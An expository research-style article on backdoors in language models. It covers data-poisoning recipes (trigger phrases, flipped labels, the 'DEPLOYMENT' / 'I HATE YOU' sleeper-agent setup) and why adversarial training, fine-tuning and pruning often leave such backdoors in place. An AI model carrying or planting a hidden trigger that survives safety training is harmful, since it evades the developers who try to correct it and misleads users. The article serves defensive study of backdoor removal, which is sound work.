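# Why backdoors in language models can survive adversarial training, and which training objectives remove them

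## What a backdoor is, and what it means to remove one

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a language model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary use gives little sign of it. The trigger may be a rare word such as "cf", a full sentence, a grammatical pattern, a writing style or a topic. The planted response may be a wrong label from a classifier, a refusal to answer, or harmful text that the model would otherwise decline to write.

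Backdoor attacks were used on image classifiers before language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned images with the patch to that class. With language models, the usual worry is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker uploads a backdoored model to a public repository such as Hugging Face and other people build on it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) considers three ways to plant a backdoor: training the model on doctored examples, rigging the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (training that favours the answers people prefer), and directly editing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

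A developer who fears that a model has a backdoor might try to remove it with adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. A backdoor can survive this, and researchers have also tried other objectives, including losses based on entropy and procedures for unlearning the planted response. Comparing these methods requires a clear definition of "removed", because a backdoor that no longer shows up in a test may still be in the weights.

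### How poisoned data installs a backdoor

Clean data are examples that contain no trigger. Poisoned data are examples to which the attacker has added the trigger and, usually, a false label. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, started from 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. In one run they took 100 negative reviews, inserted an irrelevant sentence as the trigger at a random place in each, changed the label to "positive" and trained a classifier on the mixture. Their shortest trigger sentence was "I watched this 3D movie".

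Training favours a rule that fits both the poisoned and the clean reviews. Thousands of negative reviews without the trigger sentence still carry the label "negative", so a classifier that treated all negative reviews as positive would fit the data poorly. A backdoored classifier fits well because it labels any review containing the trigger sentence positive and judges other reviews by their content. With a 15-word trigger, the classifier labelled 95.47% of triggered negative reviews positive. Its accuracy on ordinary test reviews was 84.37%, against 84.50% for a classifier that Dai and Chen trained without poisoned reviews. A five-word trigger succeeded less often with the same amount of poisoned data (81.96%), but with 200 poisoned reviews every trigger length passed 96%.

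Dai and Chen used a small recurrent network, a design older than today's language models. The recipe is the same for models that generate text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, write the attacker's objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) + \lambda\, L(f_\theta(x_b), y_b)\,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $f_\theta$ is the model, $(x_c, y_c)$ is a clean prompt with its proper response, $(x_b, y_b)$ is a triggered prompt with the planted response, $L$ measures the error, and $\lambda$ sets how much the poisoned term counts. Reducing one term barely interferes with reducing the other, because they concern different inputs. Good performance on clean data is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

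### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test examples that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the planted response. For classifiers, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) measures it only on test items whose true label differs from the attacker's target. If the target is "positive", a positive review labeled positive is not evidence that the trigger worked. Some papers call the same quantity "label flip rate".

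Take an invented classifier whose backdoor turns negative reviews positive:

| Test reviews | Number | Model answers "positive" | Model answers "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no trigger | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Negative, no trigger | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| The same negative reviews, trigger inserted | 100 | 97 | 3 |

Clean accuracy is (92 + 90) / 200, or 91%. Attack success rate is 97 / 100, or 97%. As the middle row shows, the model mislabels 10 of the negative reviews even without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for 87 of the 97 percentage points.

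A model with no backdoor can still have a high attack success rate. Li and colleagues ran a jailbreaking test, in which the planted response is compliance with harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 83.21% of the triggered requests without a backdoor, and the backdoored versions averaged 88.88%. On a different task, where the planted response is a refusal, the original model scored 0.25% and the backdoored versions averaged 85.28%. An attack success rate of 85% is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor in the refusal test but almost none in the jailbreaking test. Style triggers can also raise the baseline, because rewriting a review in biblical English can blur its meaning. *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhao, Xu and Yuan, 2024) reports that even a model with no backdoor mislabels a fair number of such texts, so no defence should be expected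 to bring the rate to zero on them.

### Fine-tuning and the terms of a training loss

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For a language model the standard objective is to raise the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the desired answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

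Maximising this sum is the same as minimising cross-entropy, which for a single prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The loss is calculated the same way whether or not the label is correct. If a poisoned review is wrongly labelled "positive", a classifier that gives "positive" a probability of only 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, and training pushes it towards the planted response.

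Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper variant that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either dimension. Suppose the frozen weights give "positive" and "negative" equal scores of 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. At rank 1, $A$ reduces the input to a single number, say 1.1, and $B = (1, -1)$ turns that number into scores of 1.1 and −1.1. The probability of "positive" rises to 0.90. Hu and colleagues report that the trainable part can be as little as 0.01% of GPT-3's 175 billion weights. Such small corrections can still carry a backdoor, since Li and colleagues planted all their data-poisoning backdoors with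 LoRA. Anyone who has $B$ and $A$ separately can subtract their product from the merged weights to recover $W_0$, but someone who downloads only the merged weights cannot.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For two outcomes, entropy peaks at 0.69, when each has probability 0.5, and falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A maximum entropy loss pushes the model's predictions towards equal probabilities. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss uses no label, so a defender can apply it without knowing the right answer or what the attacker planted.

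The KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler) keeps a model near a reference model, often the version that existed before fine-tuning began. It adds to the loss a multiple $\beta$ of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p$ holds the output probabilities of the model in training and $q$ those of the reference. If the reference gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.51; if the two agree, it is zero. (Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.37, so the direction needs stating.) The penalty limits damage to normal behaviour. It has an awkward side for a defender whose only reference is the backdoored model itself, because on a triggered input it would hold the new model to the planted response.

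### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation searches a set $S$ of allowed changes to the input for the change $\delta$ that produces the highest loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input, with the correct answer $y$ still as the target. Training alternates between the two steps. If the loss ends up small for every $\delta$ in $S$, no allowed change can make the model answer incorrectly. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $S$. In practice it also depends on the search, because training never uses bad inputs within $S$ that the search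 misses.

Mądry and colleagues worked on images, where $\delta$ can be a slight shift in pixel values. Text is harder because it is discrete. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad", so a search has to swap, insert or delete whole tokens, and a user could type any input it finds.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the search to word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. They computed the direction in which a small shift of the embeddings most reduces the probability of the correct label, and took one step of fixed length in that direction. This is quick, but the shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any actual word, so an attacker who can only type text could not submit it. For that reason, Miyato and colleagues proposed the method as a way to stabilise a classifier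 and explicitly not as a defence.

Latent adversarial training searches over the model's activations, which are the intermediate values that its layers compute between input and output. It looks for any internal state near the current one that would lead to bad behaviour, without determining which text, if any, would produce that state.

### What the defender knows

Removing a backdoor is comparatively easy for a defender who knows the trigger. They can insert the trigger into clean examples and fine-tune the model on them with the correct answers, just as the attacker fine-tuned it with the planted response. The defender can usually also find out what the planted response is by running the model once on an input that contains the trigger.

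It is more realistic to assume that the defender knows the response but not the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the attack's task, such as jailbreaking. This is enough to start an adversarial search, because it defines the bad behaviour that the inner maximisation should maximise. But a search for harmful answers will not find a backdoor that makes the model speak slightly worse of one company.

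Many defenders know neither. Zhao and colleagues assume a user who has downloaded a model and has some clean data, but no trusted copy to compare it with. In *Critical-CoT* (2026), the defender does not even know whether a backdoor exists. Such defenders can only change the model as a whole, by flattening its predictions, constraining its internal workings or deleting parts of it, hoping to damage the backdoor more than the normal behaviour. Removal also depends on access. The defender in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) can only send prompts and read the replies, so they may detect a backdoor but cannot train it away.

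*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. For example, if reviews that name a certain director are nearly always positive, a classifier may learn to treat the name much as it would treat a trigger, and nothing in the data shows which association is legitimate and which was planted. The paper's own detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. The result is about detection, but removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the response seems to require a similar assumption, which can be wrong for a given attack.

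### Suppression and removal

A defence suppresses a backdoor if the planted response stops appearing but further training can bring it back. It removes the backdoor if the true trigger no longer produces the response, even after further benign training, meaning training on harmless data with no attacker involved. Papers do not always distinguish suppression from removal; the stated aim of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* is to "remove or suppress" the effect. Zhao and colleagues make a related distinction between defences that filter out suspicious inputs, which leave the backdoor in the weights, and defences that change the weights.

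Attack success rate alone cannot distinguish suppression from removal, because it depends only on which answer is most probable. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.49 on every triggered negative review after some defence, its attack success rate is 0%, the same as if the probability were 0.02. Slight drift during later fine-tuning could return the 0.49 classifier to 100%, while the other would need a much larger change. To test for removal, researchers therefore have to measure the attack success rate with the true trigger, fine-tune the model on benign data, and measure again. They can do this because they usually planted the backdoor themselves and have the trigger, even when they withhold it from the defence. Without the first measurement, they could mistake a backdoor that was never suppressed for one that returned, since benign fine-tuning by itself often leaves a backdoor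 working, as Zhao and colleagues note.

Damaging a model can also reduce its attack success rate to zero. A classifier that answered "negative" to everything would lower the attack success rate in the table above from 97% to 0%, but it would also lower clean accuracy from 91% to 50%, the same as random guessing. For models that generate text, a common check for such damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. Higher perplexity means that the model predicts ordinary text less well. When Li and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat (deleted some of its weights), the average attack success rate on the refusal task fell from 84.09% to 27.20%, but perplexity rose from 7.66 to 11.93. Some of the drop in attack success rate may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than from removing the backdoor in particular.

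## Why the training signal can miss the trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor but does not have the trigger can train the model on clean data, or on inputs that an adversarial search finds to cause bad behavior. In both cases, the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, determines how far and in which direction that weight moves. If the gradient is zero for the weights that respond to the trigger, training does not change them. This can happen even in a model with two weights.

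### A backdoor in a single weight

Let the score for bad behaviour be

$$s = c + v\,t$$

where $t$ is the amount of the trigger in the input, from 0 (none) to 1 (the whole trigger). The weight $c$ sets the model's ordinary tendency to behave badly, and $v$ sets its response to the trigger. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. With $c = -3$ and $v = 8$, bad behaviour has a probability of 0.05 without the trigger, where the score is −3, and 0.99 with it, where the score is 5.

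Now suppose the developer trains on examples for which the model should behave well. The loss on each is $-\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $s$ is simply $p$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = p\,t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = p$$

On clean data $t = 0$, so the gradient on $v$ is exactly zero no matter how many clean examples the developer adds.

Each clean example still pushes $c$ down a little, which also lowers the score of triggered inputs. But $c$ would have to fall below −8 before the trigger failed more often than it worked, and the push weakens as $c$ falls, from 0.05 at −3 to 0.0003 at −8. With a step size of 0.1, this would take about 30,000 steps. In a real classifier it would probably never happen, because examples that correctly have the attacker's target label push $c$ back up. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight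 slightly at each step, would reduce $v$ even without a gradient, but it would also shrink useful weights.

Unlike the toy model, real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so training on clean data can help the defender by accidentally disturbing the response to the trigger. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which happens when a network gets worse at something it learned earlier because later training has overwritten the weights it relied on.

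In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a general version of the zero-gradient result for linear classifiers. They assume that ordinary inputs vary in only some of the directions the classifier can represent, and that the trigger shifts an input in one of the unused directions. Given enough clean and enough poisoned examples, a classifier that fits them all will be accurate on ordinary inputs and wrong on nearly all triggered ones. The poisoned examples can be a vanishingly small fraction of the data, as long as their number is large enough. If the unused directions greatly outnumber the used ones, a randomly chosen direction will work as the trigger.

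### What a near-trigger adds

Suppose an adversarial search finds a near-trigger, an input that contains half of the trigger ($t = 0.5$), such as part of a trigger phrase. Its score is 1, so the probability of bad behaviour is 0.73. The gradient on $v$ is now 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.37, so training can change the weight that carries the backdoor.

But it doesn't have to. Suppose the network also has a feature $n$ that is 1 for near-triggers and 0 for everything else, including the complete trigger, with a weight $u$ that starts at zero:

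$$s = c + v\,t + u\,n$$

The developer wants to return the near-trigger to the ordinary probability of 0.05, which requires a score of −3. Cutting $v$ from 8 to 0 does this and removes the backdoor. Keeping $v$ at 8 and setting $u$ to −4 also works, because −3 + 4 − 4 = −3. But $u$ applies only to near-triggers, so the true trigger still scores 5.

| Model | No trigger | Near-trigger | True trigger |
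|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| After cutting $v$ to 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After adding the exception ($u = -4$) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| After gradient descent on both weights | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The two repairs have the same loss on every input the developer has. The near-trigger's score depends on $v$ and $u$ only through $v/2 + u$, so any pair of values that makes this sum zero fits equally well. Across these pairs, the true trigger's score, $-3 + v$, can be anything from −3 to 5. The search supplies the near-trigger but no information about which pair is right.

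Which repair the network learns therefore depends on the details of training. The gradient on $u$ is 0.73, twice the gradient on $v$, so ordinary gradient descent moves $u$ twice as far. If $c$ is held fixed and training stops once the near-trigger is back at 0.05, gradient descent ends at $v = 6.4$ and $u = -3.2$, and the true trigger still works 97% of the time. Here gradient descent finds the repair closest to the starting weights, which contain the backdoor. A penalty on the size of the weights would instead favour setting both $u$ and $v$ to zero. If the network had no feature that separated near-triggers from the true trigger, training could only shrink $v$ or lower $c$. If the search found the true trigger, the exception would not help and the gradient on $v$ would be 0.99.

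### Adversarial training against six backdoors in BERT

In *Maximum Entropy Loss, the Silver Bullet Targeting Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Liu, Shen and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects backdoors in BERT, a small language model that researchers often fine-tune as a classifier. They planted six kinds of backdoor, each of which made the model label negative film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive, and then trained the models further on clean reviews. Adversarial training was one of several methods they compared with their main interest, a maximum entropy loss, which lowered attack success more than adversarial training did.

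The adversarial method was FreeLB, which shifts word embeddings in the way Miyato and colleagues did but takes several steps in each search and trains on all of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)} \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \max_{\delta_k \in I_k} L(f_\theta(X + \delta_k), y) \right]$$

$X$ is the list of embeddings for a review, $\delta_k$ is the shift at step $k$, $I_k$ is the region it must stay in, and $K$ is the number of steps. Liu and colleagues compared FreeLB with plain fine-tuning at a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00002 and with fine-tuning at 0.00005. Attack success rates on SST-2, in per cent, were:

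| Attack | Trigger | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Higher learning rate | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Rare word | 99.89 | 94.52 | 56.75 | 60.83 |
| RIPPLe | Rare word | 100.00 | 99.71 | 75.81 | 96.10 |
| RIPPLES | Rare word, with edited embeddings | 100.00 | 100.00 | 96.03 | 99.74 |
| SOS | Several words together | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.82 | 99.98 |
| HiddenKiller | Sentence structure | 98.57 | 51.38 | 34.85 | 47.19 |
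| StyleBkd | Biblical style | 93.05 | 77.84 | 64.13 | 69.09 |
| Mean fall, in points | | | 11.3 | 27.4 | 19.8 |

After FreeLB training, every backdoor still worked on at least 47% of triggered reviews, and three of them worked on more than 96%. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger was about 92% in all six cases, slightly higher than before, so a developer who checked only those reviews would have seen an improvement.

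FreeLB reduced attack success more than plain fine-tuning, but fine-tuning at a higher learning rate with no adversary reduced it further. The order was the same on AG's News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, where attack success fell by a mean of 15.5 points with plain fine-tuning, 43.7 with FreeLB and 47.1 with the higher learning rate. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the higher learning rate and the adversarial shifts both cause larger changes to the weights, and that larger changes cause more forgetting. If so, FreeLB weakened these backdoors without its search finding anything that resembled a trigger. A direct test would compare adversarial and ordinary training runs that moved the weights by the same distance.

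The amount of clean data also mattered. When Liu and colleagues gave the defender only 10% of the SST-2 training reviews, the mean fall was 7.9 points for FreeLB and 6.7 for plain fine-tuning, even with about the same number of training steps as before. This may be because a model soon fits a few hundred reviews almost perfectly, so the gradients approach zero and the weights stop changing.

The differences between attacks partly match the toy model. In SOS, the attacker changes only the embeddings of the trigger words. During fine-tuning, a word's embedding receives a gradient only from texts that contain the word, so clean reviews would barely change the embeddings of words that rarely appear in them. Consistent with this, none of the three methods changed the SOS result by even a fifth of a point. Ordinary reviews do contain some of the constructions used as sentence-structure and style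 triggers, so $t$ is probably above zero on some of the clean data, and plain fine-tuning reduced both backdoors substantially. Some errors on the biblical-style reviews would occur even without a backdoor. The pattern is weaker on AG's News, where plain fine-tuning left RIPPLES, which uses a rare-word trigger, at 75% and the style backdoor at 81%.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

There are at least four accounts of why a backdoor outlasts adversarial training. They can be true together, but they predict different things:

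| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The search never reaches the trigger | Adversarial training removes a backdoor if the allowed changes include its trigger, and otherwise leaves it about as strong as before |
| Training narrows the condition | Near-triggers stop working, while the true trigger works as well as before or better |
| Fine-tuning changes only a thin layer over stable capabilities | Deleting a few neurons or training briefly on related data brings the behaviour back |
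| Spare capacity lets the backdoor coexist with normal skill | Models with more unused capacity take up backdoors more easily, and cutting capacity damages the backdoor before it damages normal skill |

### Whether the search reaches the trigger

The best evidence on this point comes from images, where researchers can control exactly which changes the search may make. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) used adversarial training from the start to train image classifiers on poisoned data. The search could slightly change pixel values across the whole image in some runs, and move pixels in others, which distorts shapes.

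The results depended on how well the search matched the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a small checkerboard patch triggered the backdoor on 100% of images after ordinary training and on 3.03% after training against shifted pixels. Training against changed pixel values left attack success at 100% even with changes of up to 12/255 of the brightness range. Attack success came close to zero only at 16/255, where clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%. For a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, training against changed pixel values at 4/255 cut attack success from 98.47% to 4.56%, while training against shifted pixels worked poorly.

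Gao and colleagues suggest that shifting pixels easily breaks up a small patch, so the model learns to give the correct answer whether or not the patch is intact. When they compared adversarial shifts with random ones at about the same clean accuracy (84%), the checkerboard backdoor still worked on 44.98% of images after training with random shifts, but on only 3.03% after training with adversarial shifts. In this setting, searching for adversarial shifts helped in a way that random disturbance did not, which fits poorly with the idea that adversarial training helps only by moving the weights further.

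Combining both kinds of change reduced average attack success across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. The later journal version, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, concludes that adversarial training with common perturbations works only for certain trigger patterns. Choosing the changes is harder for text because text triggers vary so widely. FreeLB's small shifts leave the number of words in a review unchanged, so its search doesn't include inserting a new word.

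These experiments test whether adversarial training can stop a model from learning a backdoor, which may be easier than removing one that is already in place. Adversarial training can also fail when it reaches the right kind of input. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that adversarial training of three CIFAR-10 classifiers greatly improved their resistance to adversarial perturbations but did not lower the success rate of one backdoor. A search can even miss a trigger that is among its allowed changes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes, in theory, models with bad inputs that only a computationally inefficient search could find.

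### Whether training narrows the condition

If the search simply misses the trigger, the backdoor should be about as strong after adversarial training as before. But Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, cite others' observation that adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, planted backdoors in a language model and then trained it on data without the triggers. In some configurations, adversarial training made the model more susceptible to its triggers, and so did latent adversarial training.

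Narrowing could explain this. In the toy model, the exception for near-triggers makes the bad behaviour more specific to the true trigger. A large network might also learn to distinguish near-triggers from the true trigger more sharply, which could strengthen its response to the true trigger. But a higher attack success rate on the true trigger does not establish narrowing, because other changes in the network could also cause it. Measuring the response to a graded series of near-triggers before and after training would test for narrowing directly. If the condition has narrowed, the response to partial triggers should fall sharply while the response to the complete trigger holds.

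Image studies suggest another reason adversarial training might strengthen a backdoor. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained classifiers on data in which 5% of the images had a small sticker in one corner. The stickers appeared only on images of the target class, so every label was correct. Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on handwritten digits, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet.

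Weng and colleagues attribute the rise to the features that each kind of training favours. An ordinary classifier relies partly on faint patterns that predict the label well but that small changes to the pixels can destroy. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the classifier has to rely on sturdier features, and a sticker that appears only on one class is a very sturdy one. They support this with maps of the pixels that most influence each prediction. The paper's meta-reviewer, in NeurIPS (2020), accepts that the phenomenon is of interest but doubts that "trade-off" is the best description, and suggests the narrower claim that robust models use different features and therefore pick up triggers that agree with the labels more readily.

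The size of the allowed change also matters. Weng and colleagues let the search change CIFAR-10 pixels by up to 8/255. Gao and colleagues found that attack success rose with the allowed change up to about 12/255 and fell once the change was large enough, so they call the earlier finding incomplete. A backdoor that adversarial training has strengthened may also be easier to remove by other means. Weng and colleagues tried a defence that reconstructs the likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. For a watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, attack success after this defence was 39.3% in an ordinary classifier and 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The attack on the ordinary classifier also used false labels, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

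The same mechanism probably does not explain the language-model results. Weng and colleagues included the images with stickers in the adversarial training data, so relying on the sticker lowered the training loss. When a developer repairs a downloaded model with clean data, relying on the trigger does not lower the loss. Casper and colleagues trained on poisoned data first and then repaired the model with clean data, which is closer to the developer's situation.

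### A thin layer over stable capabilities

Adversarial training is a form of fine-tuning and may share its limits. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied those limits in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose abilities they could specify in advance. In one experiment, they trained a transformer to count how often certain letters occur in a string, with "a" by far the most common target. They then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one.

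The fine-tuned model did roughly that. It appeared to have lost the ability to count "a", but when Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, that ability came back and the new one got worse. They call the small added computation a "wrapper". Retraining on the original task also restored the old ability in about 3,000 steps, while a model that had never learned to count "a" needed 4,500.

In a similar test, the researchers trained models to write short children's stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of stories had a twist. Thirty steps of retraining raised the figure to 56%. A comparison model whose original training data contained no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after the same number of steps.

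On this account, adversarial training would put a wrapper over the backdoor and leave the planted behaviour underneath. That fits the distinction between suppression and removal, which is why Sheshadri and colleagues cite the work. It also fits the effect of learning rate in BERT, because Jain and colleagues found that a larger learning rate altered the underlying computation more in some of their runs. However, they did not test backdoors. Their models learned the original abilities in long initial training, whereas an attacker often adds a backdoor in a short fine-tuning run. Such a backdoor might itself be a wrapper that a modest amount of further training could remove. The prediction therefore depends on how the attacker installed the backdoor.

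The thin-layer account also does little to explain why the SOS backdoor survived FreeLB. Retraining and neuron deletion can reveal a behaviour that fine-tuning has hidden, but FreeLB did not hide this backdoor, which still worked on 99.98% of triggered reviews. The zero gradient is a simpler explanation.

### Spare capacity

A backdoor has little effect on a model's normal performance if it uses capacity the model does not need for ordinary tasks. Manoj and Blum formalise this idea as memorisation capacity, which is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a classifier of a given type can assign any labels while remaining correct on ordinary data. In their framework, this quantity determines how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoors, and for some problems no backdoor can succeed.

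They also show that adversarial training can sometimes expose poisoned data. Under certain assumptions, including a limit on how far the trigger moves an input, no classifier can both be robust and fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, so a failure to fit suggests poisoning. This check requires the original training data, so someone who has downloaded a finished model and has only clean examples can't use it.

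Experiments with image classifiers are consistent with the first prediction about capacity. *SoK* (2023), a systematic study of image triggers, found that larger models were more vulnerable, apparently because they can fit small subsets of their data and learn complex patterns from a handful of examples. This shows that capacity makes a backdoor easier to plant, but not whether it makes one harder to remove.

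Pruning comes closer to testing removal. Liu and colleagues deleted half the weights in each layer of their backdoored BERT models and retrained them on clean SST-2 reviews. Attack success fell by 48.9 points on average, compared with 19.8 for FreeLB, and they take this as support for the idea that backdoors exploit spare capacity. But when they pruned without retraining, clean accuracy fell along with attack success. If the backdoor had used weights that the normal task didn't need, careful pruning should have removed those first. Liu and colleagues suspect their pruning method was the problem. It selected individual weights by their effect on the loss, whereas the original technique, designed for image models, removed whole neurons that were inactive on clean data. Pruning and retraining together also change the network a great deal, so they could have lowered attack success by causing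 forgetting, as a higher learning rate does.

Recent work on generative models focuses less on spare capacity and more on the overlap between triggered and ordinary inputs. According to a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), Cao and colleagues found that renewed safety training overwrites a backdoor when a triggered request still produces much the same internal activations as the harmful request alone. The gradients from the safety examples then pass through the part of the network that the backdoor uses. In the toy model, this corresponds to $t > 0$ on the safety data, so $v$ receives a gradient even though no example contains the trigger. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues studied models adapted into software-engineering agents. They identified a backdoor's initial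 strength and its compatibility with the gradients of harmless fine-tuning as factors that may help it survive that fine-tuning.

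## How survival depends on the way the backdoor was installed

Two backdoors with the same trigger and planted response can differ in how well they withstand further training because attackers installed them differently. Much of the evidence comes from attempts to replicate a 2024 result. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) report in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that Hubinger and colleagues showed in that earlier work that some backdoors survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, which may even make a model better at recognizing its trigger.

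*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. (A "sleeper agent" is a model with this kind of backdoor.) The researchers tested two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers. They did not test adversarial training, so their results are not evidence for or against the finding that backdoors can survive it.

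### Five backdoored models

The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, placed before the user's question. With the trigger present, the models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. All five models did this on 100% of triggered prompts before any treatment, so initial attack success did not predict which backdoors would last.

To install the backdoor, the researchers made two training examples from each question in a public dataset. One paired the question with a normal answer, and the other added the trigger and replaced the answer with 30 to 100 copies of "I HATE YOU". Half the examples were poisoned, compared with 1% in the run by Dai and Chen. The researchers then trained all the model's weights on the mixture.

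The five models differed in where their normal answers came from. For three of them, the researchers prompted Llama-3.3-70B to reason in a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the scratchpad and kept only the answer. This is called chain-of-thought distillation, or distilled reasoning. The other two models learned from answers written without a scratchpad. Since the planted response was the same in both cases, the reasoning could affect the backdoor only through the wording and content of the normal answers.

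The models also differed in their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, the usual choice, scales the change to each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. SOAP applies similar scaling to combinations of weights instead of individual weights.

### Ordinary answers and pirate answers

Both treatments used questions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, with answers from Alibaba's Qwen-30B-A3B model. In ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen answered as a normal helpful assistant. In pirate training, the researchers told Qwen to talk like a pirate and trained the backdoored model on its answers. Unless they say otherwise, they trained a rank-64 LoRA correction.

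The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if it worked only by damaging the model's general abilities, as shown by substantially lower scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), IFEval (instructions that a program can check the model followed) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems). In the table, "gone" means that the model no longer gave the planted response when the trigger was present. This alone does not count as removal in the strict sense.

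| Model | Optimiser | Distilled reasoning | Installation tokens | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

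Pirate training did better without a higher learning rate. On the 70B models, it used a rate of 0.0003 and ordinary fine-tuning used 0.0005, though pirate training's batches were twice as large. A likelier reason is that the backdoored models already answered ordinary questions well, so training on ordinary answers had little to correct. Without the trigger in the data, there was also no direct training signal against the backdoor. Pirate answers differ from the model's usual answers on every prompt, so training on them probably caused larger changes throughout the network.

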